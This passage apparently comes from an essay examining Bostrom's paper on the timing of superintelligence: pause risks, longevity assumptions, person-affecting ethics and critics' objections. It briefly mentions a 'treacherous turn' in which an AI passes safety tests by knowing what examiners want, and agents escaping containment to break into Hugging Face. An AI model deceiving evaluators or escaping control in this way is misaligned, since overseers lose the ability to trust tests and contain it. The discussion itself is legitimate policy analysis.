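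In a more elaborate version, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is. They start with seven equally likely levels of risk between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. By the first test, the average has fallen to 40%. The estimate then drops to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. The best policy is therefore to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than set a date in advance.

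Passing a safety test should change the developers' estimate only if dangerous systems fail the test more often than safe ones. In Bostrom's own "treacherous turn" scenario, a machine passes because it knows what the examiners want. If every system passed, the estimate would stay at 40%.

The plan also requires developers to keep a finished AGI contained while they study it. A few months after the paper appeared, OpenAI failed to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Pausing late gives researchers the most to study, but the system they have to contain is also at its most dangerous. This is a reason to start some of the delay earlier, even if a year of research then improves safety less.

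### How a pause can go wrong

A model can choose a launch date, but nobody controls the date in real life. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- It might come too early, achieve nothing visible, and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters.
- Development might move to less careful countries, secret programmes or, if the rules exempt national security, the military.
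- Better chips and algorithms might create the kind of overhang that More feared.
- The system of inspection and enforcement might become totalitarian.
- A temporary pause might become permanent.

Bostrom compares the last danger to a swimmer's repeated delay in getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may prefer to wait a little longer. A LessWrong commenter suspected that the model had the same fault and that its answer would be "three more years" every year. The remaining wait actually gets shorter, because the risk falls during the wait while the risk level at which launching is optimal stays the same.

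Bostrom is most favourable to a pause by the leading developer, which could use its lead to work on safety. Such a pause would end on its own when a competitor caught up. Government moratoria and international bans could last longer, but they could also remain in place after they had served their purpose. He sees some room for a short-term agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle.

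An AI developer's lead lasts only a few months, and a race to AGI could shorten it further, so Bostrom's advice to move quickly in the first stage may use up the time he wants for the second. His list of ways a pause could go wrong gives no probabilities, so Goertzel's complaint about mistaking the possible for the likely also applies. Several items describe a pause that fails because some developers ignore it. These are reasons to work on verification, but they count less against a pause that every developer observes.

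### The assumed cure and who would get it

Some commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point, and that under his fuller models an immediate launch would not be best in every ordinary case, even if people could live for a billion years.

A friendly superintelligence might not cure ageing. Suppose the chance that it would is 10%, and that otherwise people live as long as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the simple limit, which values distant years as much as near ones, is still 77%. With an ordinary discount rate of 3%, however, the limit falls to about 7%, so doubt about the cure leaves almost no case for launching.

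Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer launch. A commenter fairly complained that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough. In the discussion, Bostrom says that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that this is another reason to pause late. David Wood's planned mouse experiment would provide some of the missing evidence on how likely a breakthrough is.

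Not everyone might get the treatment, either. If one person in ten received it, average remaining life would again be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk 77%, but the other nine would face a 77% risk of death for no benefit. One commenter imagined that only 3,000 billionaires would live for 1,400 years. That would raise the world's average remaining life by about four and a half hours, which would justify a risk of roughly one in 80,000.

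Bostrom sets aside the question of which people and countries would gain most from a launch. His prioritarian argument depends on the answer, because poor people have a reason to want superintelligence early only if they can expect to share its benefits. The Technoprogressive Declaration demanded universal access to anti-ageing treatment. Bostrom's formula assumes such access, but no government has promised it.

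The LessWrong commenter cousin_it raised the possibility of an outcome worse than early death, in which a few powerful people align a superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models can't represent such an outcome because they give every year of life a positive value.

### People who do not exist yet

Olle Häggström, who has called Bostrom one of the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the passage that limits Bostrom's argument to existing people a "deniability clause". He says it lets Bostrom answer attacks on the paper's reckless conclusions by saying that he was only working out where one moral view leads. Häggström argues that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

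Bostrom gave roughly that answer on LessWrong, though to a different audience. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or claim to endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure about ethics gives several theories shares of the vote. Working out what each theory implies is normal practice in philosophy, and he had done this for the impersonal view in earlier papers.

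The commenter habryka called the paper's outlook "deeply sociopathic" and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for a very slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future people, and often leave debts to their successors. But caring less about future people is different from not caring at all. Habryka suggested asking any politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life, and was confident that almost all of them would call it a catastrophe.

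Public opinion may be less clear than he supposes. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The finding gives Bostrom some support, although it doesn't show that people are indifferent to extinction.

The reader who found the error in the table also used the model to raise a more damaging objection. He asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the selfish optimum is to wait eight months, which gives people an average of 1,120 more years. People willing to accept 10% less, or 1,008 years, would wait eleven years. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait cuts the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%. With the same sacrifice, an immediate launch was no longer the best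 choice in any case in the main table, and every delay lasted at least four years.

The short waits depend heavily on giving future people no weight. A moral parliament that gave the impersonal view even a modest share of the votes would probably favor a much longer wait than the person-affecting view alone would.

Another weakness of the surgery analogy is that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Häggström points out that the paper never mentions consent and finds the omission shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This resembles the condition of public buy-in in the Statement on Superintelligence.

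When the researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar point on LessWrong, Bostrom replied that someone can analyse a patient's options without taking away the patient's decision. That defends the analysis but does not give a company permission to act on it, and Bostrom expects the processes that decide the outcome to be less than fully legitimate.

### The afterlife of the 97% figure

Kulveit also predicted that people would use the calculations as vague support for developing AI quickly, despite the limits stated alongside them. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* states that superintelligence raises expected lifespan even with "up to 97% chance of extinction". This accurately describes the first model's result, but a reader could easily mistake it for a recommendation.

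Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On LessWrong, the reader who had recoded the model used this to construct a second deal, in which someone kills 97% of people for certain and gives the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, the same as in the original gamble. Almost everyone would think this deal monstrous. Yet the original gamble looks worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the second deal is certain to leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

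Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would probably mislead people. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both distinctions are reasonable, but the simple formula includes neither, since it calculates only average life expectancy.

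Bostrom is partly to blame for the misreading. He titled the table containing the 97% limit "Acceptable AI-risk" and wrote in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are often "worth accepting". He also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical summary shortly after saying that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

### A different question from "Astronomical Waste"

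Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" reached nearly the opposite practical conclusion. He now summarises it as showing that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk.

Suppose civilisation could flourish for a million years. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100,000 of that future, so someone who counts all the people in it should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. On the person-affecting view, the same delay could mean death for hundreds of millions of people who would otherwise have had very long lives.

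The timing rule can be applied to both views. For people now alive, the danger in waiting is their yearly risk of death. For someone concerned with all future generations, it is mainly the yearly risk that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first. If that risk is 0.1% a year, superintelligence would remove it, and *k* = 0.2, the launch level becomes 0.001/(0.2 + 0.001), or about 0.5%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is then 23 years instead of 7.7.

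Bostrom therefore didn't need to change his mind about extinction to write the 2026 paper, because it addresses a different question from his earlier work. He had already written in his 2014 book that reducing existential risk was the main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. His fear of a permanent ban is not new either, since it follows from his 2002 definition of existential risk.

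But Bostrom's emphasis has clearly changed. He originally planned to analyse both the person-affecting and impersonal views, but according to the note above the LessWrong version, the impersonal half "might never get done". Häggström had noticed hints of the new position in an October 2025 interview. Bostrom also told LessWrong readers that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

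In his replies there, he does not say how many votes each view has in his moral parliament. In the worked example, someone who held the person-affecting view would launch at a risk of about one in nine, while someone who held the impersonal view would wait until the risk fell to one in two hundred.
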